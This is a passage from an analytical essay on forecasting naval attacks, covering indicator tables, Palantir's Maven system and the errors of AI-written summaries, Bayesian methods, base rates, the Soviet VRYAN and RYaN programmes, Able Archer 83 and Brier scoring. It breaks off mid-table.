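If capability is 0.95, intent is 0.02 and the remaining term is 0.8, the result is about 1.5%. More evidence of capability can barely change this, since that term is already close to 1. Raising intent from 0.02 to 0.2 raises the result to 15%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about intent, which ship tracks do the least to settle.

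Steinberg explains that intent is harder to estimate than position. A tracker uses strong physical models, because a ship can't jump 100 miles, and its gate excludes most reports as irrelevant. Models of how people and groups behave are weak, and there is no gate to limit the evidence of intent, which might be a speech, a fuel contract or an empty hospital ward. He adds that human behavior is complex but not random, which is true but doesn't provide a likelihood ratio for weighing that evidence.

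A government can send a fleet to sea before deciding what to do with it. There is then no settled intent to detect, and a good opportunity may help to create one. Steinberg's model includes one side's estimate of how the other side assesses it, which matters because the adversary is also watching and may read defensive ship movements as a threat. A forecast of the adversary's actions is therefore incomplete unless it states what the commander's own forces are assumed to be doing.

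### Exercise or attack?

Suppose twenty warships leave port with four tankers and two hospital ships. An anomaly detector will correctly flag this as unusual. But it compares the sailing with ordinary days, while the commander needs to compare an attack with a large exercise. The table makes that comparison based on what each activity requires, not on a count of past cases, so the direction of each entry is more reliable than any number assigned to it.

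| Observation | If it is an exercise | If it is an attack | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers and hospital ships sail | Likely, to practise refueling and treating casualties | Likely, to supply the fleet and treat real casualties | Poorly |
| Official notices close an area of sea for fixed dates | Usual, to keep merchant ships away from live firing | Possible, as cover | Slightly |
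| Crews load weapons | Practice rounds and a few live ones | Full loads, with more stocks moved forward | Well, if anyone can observe it |
| Medical services prepare ashore | Mostly simulated casualties | Extra blood collected, hospital wards emptied | Well |
| Other forces react | Most keep their routine | Submarines sail, aircraft disperse, commanders cancel leave | Well, though a very large exercise may include some of this |
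| The announced end date passes | Ships go home | Ships stay out, or have already attacked | Well, but perhaps too late |

Suppose hospital ships sail in nine out of ten attacks and six out of ten large exercises. The likelihood ratio for attack over exercise is then only 1.5. If medical services collect extra blood before half of attacks but only one in twenty exercises, the ratio for blood collection is 10. The ratios differ because a navy that only wants practice has good reason to simulate measures that waste supplies or harm patients, such as collecting blood that will spoil or emptying hospital wards.

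Most of the useful rows describe events in port, on land or in other services, which even a perfect picture of the fleet at sea would not show. Evidence of these events is likely to come from imagery of bases, intercepted messages and written reports.

The table also leaves out a third possibility, that the adversary wants to frighten someone. A government making a threat may go to the expense of loading live weapons and cancelling leave because other countries will notice. An analyst who compares only "exercise" with "attack" will probably count a bluff as an attack. An exercise can also become an attack once underway, so evidence that the sailing was planned as an exercise becomes less useful over time.

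### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-documented American system for combining such evidence. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 program for labelling drone video. The Marine Corps describes the system as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform that integrates "strategic, operational, and tactical data", according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

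A Reuters report, published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), lists the system's inputs as satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports. In its demonstrations, Palantir put the number of data sources above 150, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Neither article gives the number of maritime sources.

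A separate Palantir product, MetaConstellation, takes in ship transponder data and signals from satellites, radars and acoustic detectors. The company claims that it answers questions in plain English and can alert users when a rule they have written is met, which would suit a list of warning indicators. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) attributes these claims to Palantir and criticizes journalists for often repeating its marketing without scrutiny.

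In the demonstrations Tom's Hardware describes, Maven draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones, then proposes which weapon to assign to each target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. His figure doesn't include how many of the recommendations were right. Palantir says that humans select and approve the targets.

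The public accuracy figures are older and less impressive. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, says Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure object recognition rather than judgments of posture, and the software may have improved a good deal since then.

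Maven's spread is easier to document than its accuracy. In May 2024, Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a contract would extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users that month, four times as many as two years earlier. By September 22, a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

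A fivefold rise in six months is possible after an order like that, but the counts may not measure the same thing. Palantir's technology chief told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, while the Tom's Hardware figures imply about 5,000 active users that March. The larger count could include people who opened an account once and are no longer active.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, estimated that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. He said in September that Maven was expanding into force disposition, modeling and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. He may well have meant the disposition of American forces rather than an adversary's, because he mentioned it alongside logistics, readiness and munitions stocks.

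The evidence from the sea services is thinner. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands on October 1, 2026, and that some 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. Marines now file their situation reports through it. Harper's *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* reported that the Coast Guard was still pursuing the system in November. None of these accounts describes a fleet headquarters using Maven to decide whether an adversary is about to attack.

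### Language models that read and summarize reports

Maven also contains large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their role is known mainly from press reports. Military Times reported that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. A BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, says officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. The briefs matter more for warning than the target lists do, but the account of them comes from one unnamed person to whom Palantir had demonstrated the system.

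Sources disagree about which AI models Maven uses. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026 over limits on how the military could use Claude. On September 10 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in the week before its October report. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's technology chief has since listed models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements. The models behind the briefs changed within a few months, so error rates measured on one model may not hold for the next.

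Public accounts don't give Maven's exact design, but the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which works like this:

1. A program cuts the reports into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way and finds the closest passages, perhaps ten of them.
3. It gives those passages and the question to the language model, which writes an answer.

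The search can introduce errors before the model writes anything. If an officer asks whether the hospital ships are preparing for an attack, the search favors passages that resemble the question. A year-old notice scheduling the exercise might rank eleventh and never reach the model, which receives only the top ten passages. The summary would then be faithful to those passages and still mislead the officer. The search may also return an outdated report. Former military officials blamed outdated data supplied by humans for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

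The writing step adds other errors because nothing in it guarantees that each sentence matches a passage. Suppose a port worker of untested reliability reports on Monday that a hospital ship may take on extra blood. On Tuesday, a satellite image shows two trucks with unknown contents beside a hospital ship. A model asked for one sentence might write: "The hospital ship loaded blood supplies on Tuesday, according to a port source and satellite imagery."

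That sentence reads well but is wrong in several ways. It drops "may" and the doubt about the worker. It treats two reports, which may concern different ships, as two confirmations of one event. It also says that loading took place, which nobody had observed.

The damage can be calculated. Keep the earlier assumption that extra blood is ten times as likely before an attack (50%) as before an exercise (5%), and assume that a ship then loads it. Suppose the port worker would report loading 60% of the time when it was happening and 20% of the time when it wasn't. The probability of getting his report is then

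before an attack: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

before an exercise: 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.22,

so his report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, not 10. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 9, the report should raise the probability from 10% to about 17%. A reader who trusts the summary will raise it to 53%.

Each added processing step gives errors another chance to go unnoticed. The company Primer markets a system that filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it into English and summarizes the translation. Wood and colleagues point out that a system poorly trained on a dialect may misclassify a harmless local expression as suspicious. The summary would then present the expression in ordinary English, so a reader who sees only the summary would have no reason to question it.

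Human analysts also drop caveats and misread sources, so the useful comparison is between their error rate and the AI's. No public account of Maven gives an error rate for its summaries. A tester could measure it by splitting each summary into single claims and checking each claim against the original reports, which would catch invented claims and merged sources. The tester would need to count missing caveats separately, because a summary can leave out an important caveat even when every statement in it is true. Small error rates also add up. If each sentence has a 2% chance of a serious error, independently of the others, a fifteen-sentence brief has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

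The case for automation is still strong. Defense officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill. An analyst who spent two minutes on each page would finish 240 in an eight-hour shift, so reading them all would take 25,000 analysts. No staff that size exists, so without software most pages would go unread. "Process" may mean only indexing, but even an index would help. Software also doesn't slow down at night, and it can check every new report against every indicator on a list. If the report about blood supplies is one page among millions, finding it is valuable even if the software then summarizes it badly.

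Faster analysis is less useful if people have no time to read the results. Palantir's technology chief claims that planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, Clubic reported. That vendor figure works out to about 14 seconds per strike. In March, Whitworth announced a plan for Maven to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, with "no human hands" involved, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. The article predates that deadline, so it doesn't show whether the plan was carried out.

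Finding reports and rewriting them are separate jobs, and most of the benefit for warning comes from finding them. A system could find the port worker's report among millions and show the officer the worker's original sentence, with the date and the note on his reliability. The officer would take a few seconds longer to read this than the summary, but it would keep the word "may".

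## Turning indicators into a probability of attack

After a system finds the port worker's report, someone still has to decide how much it should change the estimated probability of an attack. Staffs can do this by hand for one report but not for several hundred, so they use a formula or a trained model to combine them. The resulting probability depends heavily on how often attacks are assumed to happen and whether the indicators are assumed independent, but these assumptions rarely appear on the screen.

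### Defining the event and the time window

"A 5% chance of conflict" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as conflict and over what period. A usable definition might be that the adversary's forces fire on a US or allied ship, aircraft or base within the next seven days. Anyone can check after seven days whether that happened. The staff also has to decide beforehand whether borderline cases count, such as a ramming, a warning shot or a drone launched by a proxy.

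The probability of attack depends heavily on the length of the window it covers. If the chance of attack is 1 in 2,000 on any given day, and the days are independent, it is about 0.35% over a week, 1.5% over a month and 17% over a year. Two analysts who agree completely could therefore report 0.35% and 17% if one used a week and the other a year. The start of the window matters too, because if it begins when the data are collected and they take two days to reach the commander, a seven-day warning has only five days left.

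### Weighted indicator lists

In the oldest method, analysts list the events they would expect before an attack, give each one a weight, and add up the weights of those that have occurred. When the total passes a threshold, the staff issues a warning.

In many lists the weights are rough scores from 1 to 5 that the analysts agreed on in discussion. They can use the total to rank one week against another, but it isn't a probability. To turn a score of 30 into a probability, the staff would need to know how often past weeks with that score ended in an attack, and there have been too few attacks to tell.

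A list can produce a true probability if each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and the sum starts from the base rate. This is Bayes' rule with addition in place of multiplication:

log₁₀(odds of attack) = log₁₀(prior odds) + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Suppose an adversary cancels leave, disperses its aircraft and sends its submarines to sea, and each of these indicators appears before 72.5% of attacks and on 5.75% of quiet days. Each has a likelihood ratio of about 12.6, which gives it a weight of 1.1 (the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). With a base rate of 1 in 2,000, the sum starts at −3.3. If all three indicators appear, the total is −3.3 + 3.3 = 0, which is even odds, or a 50% chance of attack.

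That answer is correct only if the three indicators are independent of each other, given whether an attack is coming. They probably aren't, because a single order to raise readiness could cause all three.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of what causes what, with a table of probabilities for each link. In this example, an arrow would run from "attack" to "readiness order", and others from the order to each of the three indicators. Suppose the adversary issues such an order before 90% of attacks and on 1% of quiet days, perhaps for exercises. Each indicator has an 80% chance of appearing if the order is in force and a 5% chance if it isn't. These figures give the 72.5% and 5.75% used above, so the list and the network describe the same indicators.

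The network calculates the chance of seeing all three together:

if an attack is coming: 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.461

if not: 0.01 × 0.8³ + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0052.

The likelihood ratio is about 88 rather than the list's figure of 2,000, which is 12.6 cubed, and this lowers the probability of attack from 50% to about 4%.

More indicators of the same kind would hardly help. A fourth would raise the list's estimate to 93%, but the network's would stay near 4%, because the indicators can only establish that the order exists, and the order is only 90 times as likely before an attack as at other times. To raise the network's estimate further, the staff needs evidence about why the adversary issued the order. If extra blood collection is ten times as likely when the order is for an attack as when it is for something else, finding it would raise the estimate to about 30%.

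A network's weakness is that its probabilities are hard to obtain. Even this small one needs nine, and because there have been so few attacks to count, most have to come from expert judgement. The arrows are also judgements, and whoever draws them can forget about bluffs as easily as an analyst can. Still, an officer who disagrees with a network can point to the arrow or number that looks wrong.

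### Classifiers trained on past conflicts

In the third method, a computer learns the weights from history. Each row of the training data describes one period, such as a week of relations between two countries, with columns for troop movements, hostile statements, trade and so on. A label records whether fighting began within the chosen window. A common model, logistic regression, calculates

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)),

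where the x values describe the current period and training sets the b values so that the probabilities fit the past outcomes as closely as possible. More elaborate models replace the sum in the exponent with something more flexible.

Because the classifier learns all its weights together, it doesn't need the indicators to be independent. If two of them always appear together, it splits the weight between them. However, the usual training method treats the rows of training data as independent, so it counts sixty days of one crisis as sixty separate examples.

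A model's base rate comes from its training data, which can cause a large error. Developers often train on equal numbers of attack and quiet periods, because otherwise a model could be right 99.95% of the time by never predicting an attack. Suppose a model trained this way gives a 90% chance of attack, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds of attack were 1 to 1 in its training data but are 1 to 1,999 in reality, so the corrected odds are 9 to 1,999, a probability of about 0.45%.

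A more serious problem is that most past conflicts did not involve the country being assessed, and many were fought on land. A model that has learned how border wars begin may be little help in predicting how a particular navy would start a war at sea.

| Method | What goes in | How the number arises | Base rate | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted list | Indicators and weights chosen by analysts | Adding the weights | Often missing; can be added as a starting value | Treats every indicator as separate evidence |
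| Bayesian network | A diagram of causes and a probability for each link | Applying Bayes' rule across the diagram | An explicit number that anyone can change | Only where the diagram has no link |
| Trained classifier | Past periods labelled by outcome | Fitting weights to the past | Copied from the training data | Not needed between indicators, but usual between rows |

For a rare event such as a naval attack, a network seems the best way to combine the evidence, because analysts can inspect its assumptions. A classifier trained on data from many countries could supply its starting base rate, and a plain list of indicators is enough to tell collectors what to look for. Language models can also produce a probability directly from text, and a later section covers how well they do it.

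### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Whatever the method, a commander often sees only a flag. Suppose a system flags 95% of the days on which an attack is coming and 2% of quiet days, and the base rate is again 1 in 2,000 a day. In two million days there would be 1,000 attack days and 1,999,000 quiet ones. The system would flag 950 of the first group and 39,980 of the second, so the chance that a flagged day is an attack day is

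950 / (950 + 39,980) ≈ 2.3%.

About 98% of the system's alarms are therefore false, even though it catches 95% of attacks. It gives about seven false alarms a year, and a single week-long exercise could cause all of them.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the probability of attack after a flag, which would be only 2.4% even if the system flagged every attack day. Halving the false alarms to 1% of quiet days would nearly double the probability, to 4.5%. For a flag to mean a 50% chance of attack, false alarms would have to be as rare as correct ones, falling from more than forty every six years to about one.

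The flag is still informative. It raises the probability of attack 46-fold, while a day without one has about a 1 in 39,000 chance of attack. But the base rate is uncertain, particularly for an adversary that has never attacked. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the probability of attack after the same flag is about 0.24%. Uncertainty about the base rate carries over almost in full to the final probability, and better sensors would not remove it.

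### What a probability justifies

A 2.3% chance of attack can be enough to act on. Suppose an action costs C and, if an attack comes, averts a loss L. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting has an expected cost of p × L, where p is the probability of attack. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

Under the cost-loss rule, an action is justified when the probability of attack exceeds the action's cost divided by the loss it would avert. If raising a fleet's readiness for a day costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 100 units in an attack, the threshold is 1%, so a flag that indicates a 2.3% probability of attack justifies the action. Over a year, responding to every flag would cost about 7.5 units and avert an expected loss of about 17 units.

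C is much larger for a pre-emptive strike. If the strike averts the same loss of 100 but starts a war that causes a loss of 80, the threshold is 80%. A commander who struck at 2.3% would accept a loss of 80 to avoid an expected loss of 2.3, and on 42 of every 43 flagged days would start a war when no attack was coming. If the war would cause as much loss as the attack it prevents, no probability of attack is high enough to justify the strike.

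The rule simplifies by assuming that striking does the same harm whether or not an attack is coming. If an attack is certain, part of the war's harm would occur anyway. A fuller version compares the harm H of striking when no attack was coming with the net benefit B of striking when one was, which gives a threshold of H/(H + B). If H is 80 and B is 60, the threshold is 57%, still far above 2.3%. The rule also compares acting only with doing nothing, although a commander can often send an aircraft to look first.

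Raising readiness can have harmful side effects. Repeated alarms tire crews, which may halve the loss that readiness averts. The adversary may also see the fleet preparing and become more likely to attack. If that adds one percentage point to the chance of a war costing 100 units, the cost of raising readiness rises from 1 unit to 2. Either effect alone would raise the threshold from 1% to 2%. Together they would raise it to 4%, and the 2.3% flag would no longer justify raising readiness.

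### VRYAN, a computer model of the balance of power

The Soviet Union used this method to try to calculate the danger it faced during the last decade of the Cold War. The fullest public account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret American study that an appeals panel declassified in part in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

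In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began developing a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. VRYAN went into use in 1979 and held 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force and currency reserves.

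The output was a single number. The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale:

- 70 gave a desirable margin of safety.
- 60 was enough to be safe from an American first strike.
- 40 was the critical threshold. Below it, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. The study also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the source is blacked out. The advisory board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans and could not tell how far it influenced the Politburo, but it suspected that the leaders trusted the model, since almost all of them had trained as engineers.

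VRYAN was a huge weighted list, and its score was not a probability of attack because it had no defined event, time window or base rate. The KGB's analysts linked the score to an attack by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Because they started from that assumption, the model couldn't test it. The United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union, which was some evidence against the assumption.

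The score also mixed causes with very different meanings. A failing Soviet economy and a build-up of American missiles would both lower it, but only the build-up would be evidence about American plans. Of the three parts of threat described earlier, the model measured capability and opportunity but assumed intent.

VRYAN may nevertheless have been right about Soviet weakness. American simulations that approximated it suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. But even an accurate estimate of vulnerability can be a poor guide to whether an adversary intends to exploit it.

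The evidence that VRYAN existed is reasonable but not abundant. CIA analysts called its existence "likely", and a 1988 national estimate treated the reporting as reliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, described a similar model but said it was in the Ministry of Defense. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA monograph, describes a computer-based KGB estimate from early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing ground, but the monograph's source for this is a newspaper article.

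### RYaN and its 292 indicators

The KGB also ran a separate effort in which people watched for signs of an attack. Historians usually call it RYaN, without the V for "surprise". The advisory board used "VRYAN" for both this effort and the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the human reports ever entered the model.

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched the collection programme in May 1981. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents translated East German files, including a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators under five headings: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some concerned activity around offices in Washington, including the White House parking lot. Others, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle, seem to have been copied from how the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would itself prepare for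 war.

East German intelligence reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, "though to varying degree". Fischer found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning. With a list that long, at least one indicator would appear in about nine ordinary months out of ten, even if each of the 226 had only a 1% chance of appearing in a given month, independently of the others.

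The way the KGB collected the reports made this worse. In February 1983 its headquarters ordered stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. Reports of nothing new could have been useful, because the absence of an indicator is also evidence, but headquarters kept demanding signs of war preparations. The advisory board describes how the London station tried to satisfy this demand. In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, marked "of strategic importance" and based on a British newspaper story. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to the BBC. The station also reported a local blood donor campaign, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters singled out that report for praise.

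Few of the officers in London believed an attack was coming. Gordievsky called the result a "vicious circle", in which officers sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow became alarmed and asked for more.

Likelihood ratios explain why the reports were worth so little. Extra blood collection by a military medical service might be ten times as likely before an attack as at other times, but an ordinary donor campaign is about equally likely at any time, so its ratio is close to 1. Likewise, if a station sends alarming reports whether or not an attack is coming, an alarming report from it should hardly change the odds. KGB reports also usually omitted their sources, so an analyst in Moscow could not tell that the "strategic" cable came from a newspaper.

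RYaN and VRYAN had different faults, but both grew out of the KGB's fear. The model treated American superiority as dangerous because its builders already thought so, and the collection programme produced many reports of signs of attack because headquarters had asked for them. According to the 1988 American estimate, the model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. If so, the model was increasing demand for the collection programme's reports.

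In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the indicators needed to be more precise and spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf noted that someone had to keep checking whether events amounted to a crisis.

### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

The usual test case for these systems is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise on November 7–11, 1983, in which headquarters staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. NATO ran the exercise every year, but the 1983 version used new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness through each stage of alert.

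The Soviet response was much larger than usual. According to the advisory board, Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence flights, suspended nearly all other flying from November 4 to 10 and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. American commanders learned the full extent of the response only two weeks after the exercise ended, partly because the suspension of flying overlapped with a Soviet holiday. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, had recommended against raising American readiness in response. The board judged this decision fortunate but made in ignorance.

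In May and August 1984, American intelligence estimates concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Analysts had argued that a frightened Soviet Union would have shown more signs of preparing for war. However, where they had no information about a unit's readiness, they assumed that its readiness had not changed. That assumption is sound only if American sensors would have detected a change. If the sensors would detect a newly readied unit 95% of the time, the lack of a detection is strong evidence that the unit has not been readied, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05. At a detection rate of only 30%, the ratio is 0.7 and the evidence is very weak.

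The board concluded that the fear was probably real and that in 1983 the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Historians have argued about this ever since.

Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, argues from documents newly released by the State Department's historians that the two countries came closer to nuclear war than anyone had known. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) includes testimony from a Soviet officer that his and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" while the chief of the general staff monitored the exercise. The archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, concedes that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

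On the other side, Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using Warsaw Pact archives, that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that Pact officials watched the exercise calmly. The East German files give him some support. On the day the exercise began, an East German general sent a colleague a summary of earlier talks in which the head of KGB foreign intelligence had said there were still no central decisions on RYaN. East Germany did not begin systematic collection until 1985. Andropov had said privately in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

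Fischer's views have also shifted. In his 1997 monograph, he argued that Soviet fears were genuine but exaggerated. In his essay for Schaefer and colleagues, he wrote that commentators, himself most of all, had been mesmerized by Gordievsky's material, and that a more balanced reading was now possible. He still thought the fear was real on both sides, even though the threat was not.

The evidence for a real military alert is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack or came close to ordering one. An air force can prepare for an attack that its government does not think likely, as the cost-loss rule would recommend. This conclusion could change. In *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed*, an exchange of letters with an author who took the calmer view, Jones (2017) points out that many of the Soviet actions remain blacked out in the board's study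 and that the main British report is still secret. Access has since become harder in at least one respect. In November 2025, the National Security Archive's *The Able Archer 83 Sourcebook* reported that the State Department had deleted records from an official history of the episode.

Even if Miles is right that the programme played no part in the events of November 1983, the newspaper cable and the praise for the blood donor report still show how the reporting went wrong, because both date from March 1984, four months after Able Archer. However, the account of the London station probably depends heavily on one man, Gordievsky, reporting from one office.

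### Weighing each explanation by its probability and its risk

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was more troubled by the method of the 1984 estimates than by their conclusions. The analysts had settled on one explanation and explained away whatever didn't fit. The board wanted them to set out each major explanation and give it two weights, one for the probability that it was correct and another for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The board called this comparative risk assessment.

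The board proposed three explanations for the Soviet behavior but did not assign them probabilities. The probabilities below are illustrative, with the highest given to the least alarming explanation, as the analysts of 1984 might have done.

| Explanation | Probability | Loss if wrongly rejected | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders are using propaganda to slow the American build-up | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
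| Soviet factions are exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Soviet leaders believe that the United States may strike first | 15% | 100 | 15 |

The third explanation is the least likely but deserves the most attention, because if the United States wrongly dismissed it, a provocative exercise could start a war. The board thought that acting on it wrongly would probably not raise the risk of war. If the estimate had given only the most probable explanation, the only one the president received would have been "propaganda".

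The board asked only for rough probabilities, such as "slightly better than even" or "two to one". It also endorsed an earlier panel's advice that every estimate should list future events that would change its conclusions. It acknowledged that part of its confidence about the war scare came from information nobody had in 1984.

This is the cost-loss rule without C, the cost of acting as if an explanation were true. The table's last column gives only p × L, the expected loss from ignoring each explanation, so an explanation with a large enough loss will rank first, however unlikely it is. Soviet leaders could have used the same table to justify striking first, by giving an American surprise attack a small probability and an almost unlimited loss.

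The table should therefore include the downsides of each response, including what the other side might do when it notices. Striking first would have been disastrous if the fear was mistaken. The board recommended reviewing how the United States ran its military exercises, which would have had few downsides under any of the three explanations and could have reduced the danger under the third.

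## Measuring whether stated probabilities can be trusted

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted rough odds, such as "two to one", but these are useful only if events given those odds happen about two times in three. A single forecast can't show whether they do. If a system gives a 70% chance of attack and no attack comes, the system may be wrong, or the forecast may be sound and this may be one of the three times in ten when no attack follows. Checking requires many forecasts and a written record of each, because people misremember their own predictions. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) cites research in which political analysts' memories of their forecasts shifted 10 to 15% towards what had happened.

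### Calibration and discrimination

A reliability diagram shows how well a forecaster is calibrated. It groups forecasts by stated probability on the horizontal axis and plots the share of each group that came true on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all fall on the diagonal. If events given a 90% chance happen only 60% of the time, that point falls well below the diagonal, and the forecaster is overconfident. If they happen 99% of the time, the forecaster is underconfident.

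The calibration error depends partly on how wide the groups are. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports an error of 0.0043 for a crowd's forecasts in groups one percentage point wide, and 0.0015 for the same forecasts in groups five points wide. Narrow groups hold fewer forecasts, so chance moves their points further from the diagonal. A vendor's calibration figure therefore means little unless the vendor also says how it grouped the forecasts.

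A warning system needs discrimination, the ability to tell dangerous days from quiet ones, as well as good calibration. If attacks come on 1 day in 2,000, a system that displays 0.05% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless for warning, because it never distinguishes a dangerous day from a quiet one. A system that displayed 60% before every attack and 40% on every quiet day would have perfect discrimination but very poor calibration.

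A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack day received a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet day, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

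B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)².

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Exaggerating makes an analyst's expected score worse. An analyst who believes there is a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.30 by reporting 100%.

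The score splits into three parts, which show where it came from:

B = V − D + C

V = ō(1 − ō)

D = (1/N) × Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

C = (1/N) × Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)².

Here ō is the share of all forecast events that happened. Nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, fₖ is their stated probability, and ōₖ is the share of their events that happened. V depends only on how common the events are, so the forecaster can't change it. D measures discrimination and lowers the score, while C measures miscalibration, the distance from the diagonal, and raises it.

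Suppose a staff forecasts each week for 100 weeks whether an adversary's landing group will sail. It gives an 80% chance in 40 of those weeks, and the group sails in 28 of them (70%). It gives a 10% chance in the other 60, and the group sails in 12 (20%). The group sails in 40% of all weeks, so V, the variance of the outcomes, is 0.24. D, which measures how well the forecasts separate weeks when the group sails from weeks when it doesn't, is 0.06. C, the calibration error, is 0.01. The Brier score is V − D + C, or 0.19.

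A staff that gave the base rate of 40% every week would have scored 0.24, so these forecasts, at 0.19, removed about a fifth of that error. Forecasters often do no better than the base rate. According to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the scientists in charge could partly tell which trials would meet their main goal, with an ROC area of 0.77. But they put the chance of success at about 60% on average, and only 43% of the trials succeeded. Their Brier score of 0.25 was no better than giving every trial the base rate.

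The comparison is essential when attacks are rare. The table uses the warning system from the previous section, which flags 95% of attack days and 2% of quiet days. In this example, attacks occur on 1 day in 2,000.

| What the system displays | Brier score | Attack days flagged |
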